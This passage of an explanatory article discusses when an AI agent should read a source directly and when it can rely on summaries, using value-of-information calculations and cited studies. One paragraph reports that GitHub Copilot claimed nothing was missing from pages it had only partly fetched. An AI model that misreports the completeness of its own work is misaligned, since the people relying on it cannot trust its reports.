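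The agent could also ask a second intermediary a differently framed question, such as whether the page gives any reason to doubt the result. In the earlier calculation, suppose a mistake carries a loss of 1 and the agent has one "yes". If the second report is also "yes", the agent will recommend the fertiliser, as it would have done anyway. If the second report is "no", the agent's belief returns to 0.50, where recommending and not recommending are equally good. The second report therefore has no value if the agent gathers no more evidence before deciding.

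A second report becomes useful if the agent opens the page whenever the two reports conflict. They conflict with probability 0.255, and reading the page is then worth 0.40, so this plan is worth about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for reading the page immediately. After subtracting 0.05 whenever the agent reads the page and 0.005 for the second report, the plan has a net gain of 0.084, compared with 0.07 for reading immediately. The advantage disappears if reading takes little effort or if both intermediaries tend to make the same mistake.

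An agent that opens the source should also check that it received the full text. In *Key Findings for Copilot's Web Fetch Behavior, Raw*, the tester asked GitHub Copilot to save pages exactly as it retrieved them. Even with the same page, model and prompt, it sometimes downloaded the complete file and sometimes used a tool that returns only excerpts. The agent's statement that nothing was missing was unreliable. Length limits can also cut off much of the text. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for research papers, one read returns at most 12,000 characters, about 41 per cent of the body of a typical paper.

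### Which reports to check

Researchers have tested some of the reasons for opening a source, but others rest only on calculations like those above. The best evidence is for opening a source when summaries of it conflict. In Lee and colleagues' method, two models summarise the same company filing and are told to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point. An agent then looks for claims that differ between the summaries, searches the filing for relevant terms and reads a short passage around each match. It keeps whichever summary the filing supports better.

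This reduced the proportion of filings in which a summary changed the verdict on a company's shares from 31.5 to 19.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the better instructions, which alone reduced the rate to 21.2 per cent. In a separate comparison that held the two summaries fixed, the rate was 20.3 per cent with checking conflicts and 22.3 per cent with choosing a summary at random, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking had a clearer effect on transcripts of earnings calls, where it reduced the rate from 22.2 to 18.5 per cent.

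The agent in this method only chose between summaries; letting it edit them made results worse in preliminary experiments. Conflicts would also be frequent, since summaries by different models led to different verdicts for about a quarter of the documents. Checking conflicts also cannot catch an error that both summaries share.

Indirect evidence supports opening the source when exact wording or numbers matter. The Leipzig assistant's early summaries dropped figures it needed, journalists found altered quotations in AI assistants' answers, and results with summaries in *Parthenon Law* were worst for extracting and comparing facts. These findings show where summaries fail, but not how well an agent would do if it opened the source only for such questions.

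A surprising answer is another reason to read the source. In the earlier Transformer paper example, an unexpected report raised the agent's belief in a claim from 5 to 23 per cent. Suppose acting on the claim gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Reading the paper after that report is worth 0.23. If the agent had already been 95 per cent sure of what the report would say, reading would be worth only 0.009. Yang and colleagues' "verify" instruction is the closest test of this idea, but their agents could not open the real source.

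The more strongly an agent expected to find something, the more reason it has to open the page after "not found". Suppose an intermediary misses 40 per cent of funding statements. If the agent thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the page had one, the chance is still 62 per cent after "not found". If it started at 10 per cent, the chance falls to 4 per cent. An agent should therefore check when a journal requires a funding statement, but not when the page is a short blog post. The refusals caused by the Leipzig assistant's early summaries offer some support for checking, but no study in this area seems to have tested a rule for rereading after "not found".

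The case for checking convenient answers and high-stakes decisions is also untested. A convenient answer is suspect mainly because the agent's request may have prompted it. In the table, a leading request raises the value of checking a "yes" from 0.12 to 0.18 when the loss from a mistake is set at 1. If the request was neutral, the calculation gives no extra reason to check an answer that happens to suit the agent's plan. High stakes are a reason to check only if something on the page could change the decision.

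### Can agents make this choice well?

An agent that follows these rules needs a rough idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could weigh that against the cost of looking something up. The model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and a lookup multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number between 0.1 and 0.65. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer from memory and *p*′ the chance after a lookup, the model should look up the answer when

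*p*′ × γ ≥ *p*.

The model was right 58 per cent of the time when it always looked up the answer. If a lookup halves the reward, the model should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above 29 per cent, which is half of 58.

By default, the model responded only weakly to the penalty for looking things up. It tended to answer directly if it had a plausible candidate and look up the answer otherwise. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used other questions to correct the confidence figures, then gave the model the corrected figures. Its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.226 for never looking anything up and 0.213 for always doing so.

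The gain was much larger in a toy game in which a prize lay in one of three boxes and the model could check a box, for a penalty, before choosing. Given the probabilities for each box, the model followed the best strategy in 94 per cent of games, up from 23 per cent. It could do the arithmetic only when it had the probabilities and was allowed to reason before acting. This result is more encouraging than Yang and colleagues' finding that reliability scores barely changed what agents believed, perhaps because Ding and colleagues gave the model an explicit decision with stated penalties, while the scores only accompanied a search result.

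In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation to decide when an agent should interrupt a user with a question. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and booking flights, the calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. A page is easier to consult than a person, so the same approach may work for deciding when to open a source, but the researchers did not test that.

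Telling an agent in general terms to be thorough is a poor substitute for specific triggers. When Fischer and colleagues encouraged their assistant to investigate more, the median number of tool calls rose from 10.5 to 20.5 per question, with no change in accuracy. They had more success with a limit written into the code. A developer could write the triggers into code too, for instance to open the page whenever two reports disagree or an answer will contain a direct quotation. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) proposes a more general rule for documents about regulations, which is to open the whole document only if the expected gain in evidence justifies the delay and cost. But in that design a subordinate agent may read the document and return a summary, so the main agent may still not see the text.

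Even an agent that calculates perfectly may read too little if someone else bears the consequences of its mistakes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who receives advice before choosing how much to investigate. In its example, a treatment has a value of 1 for the 30 per cent of patients at low risk, −3 for the 60 per cent who should not have it, and 3 for the 10 per cent who are severely ill.

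Without advice, the doctor orders tests that cost her 0.244, and her treatment decisions are worth 0.364 on average. If an AI system correctly identifies every severe case, she treats only those patients, and testing the rest is no longer worth the cost to her. Her decisions are then worth 0.300, a drop of 17.6 per cent. She is better off because she saves the cost of testing, but her patients are worse off, even though the advice was accurate.

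An accurate summary could lead an agent to skip a page that would have improved its advice. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a fertiliser working or not working. It can happen with three, such as the fertiliser working everywhere, only on irrigated land, or nowhere. If the developer pays for the tokens and the farmer bears the loss from bad advice, the agent should use the farmer's loss when calculating whether to read the page.
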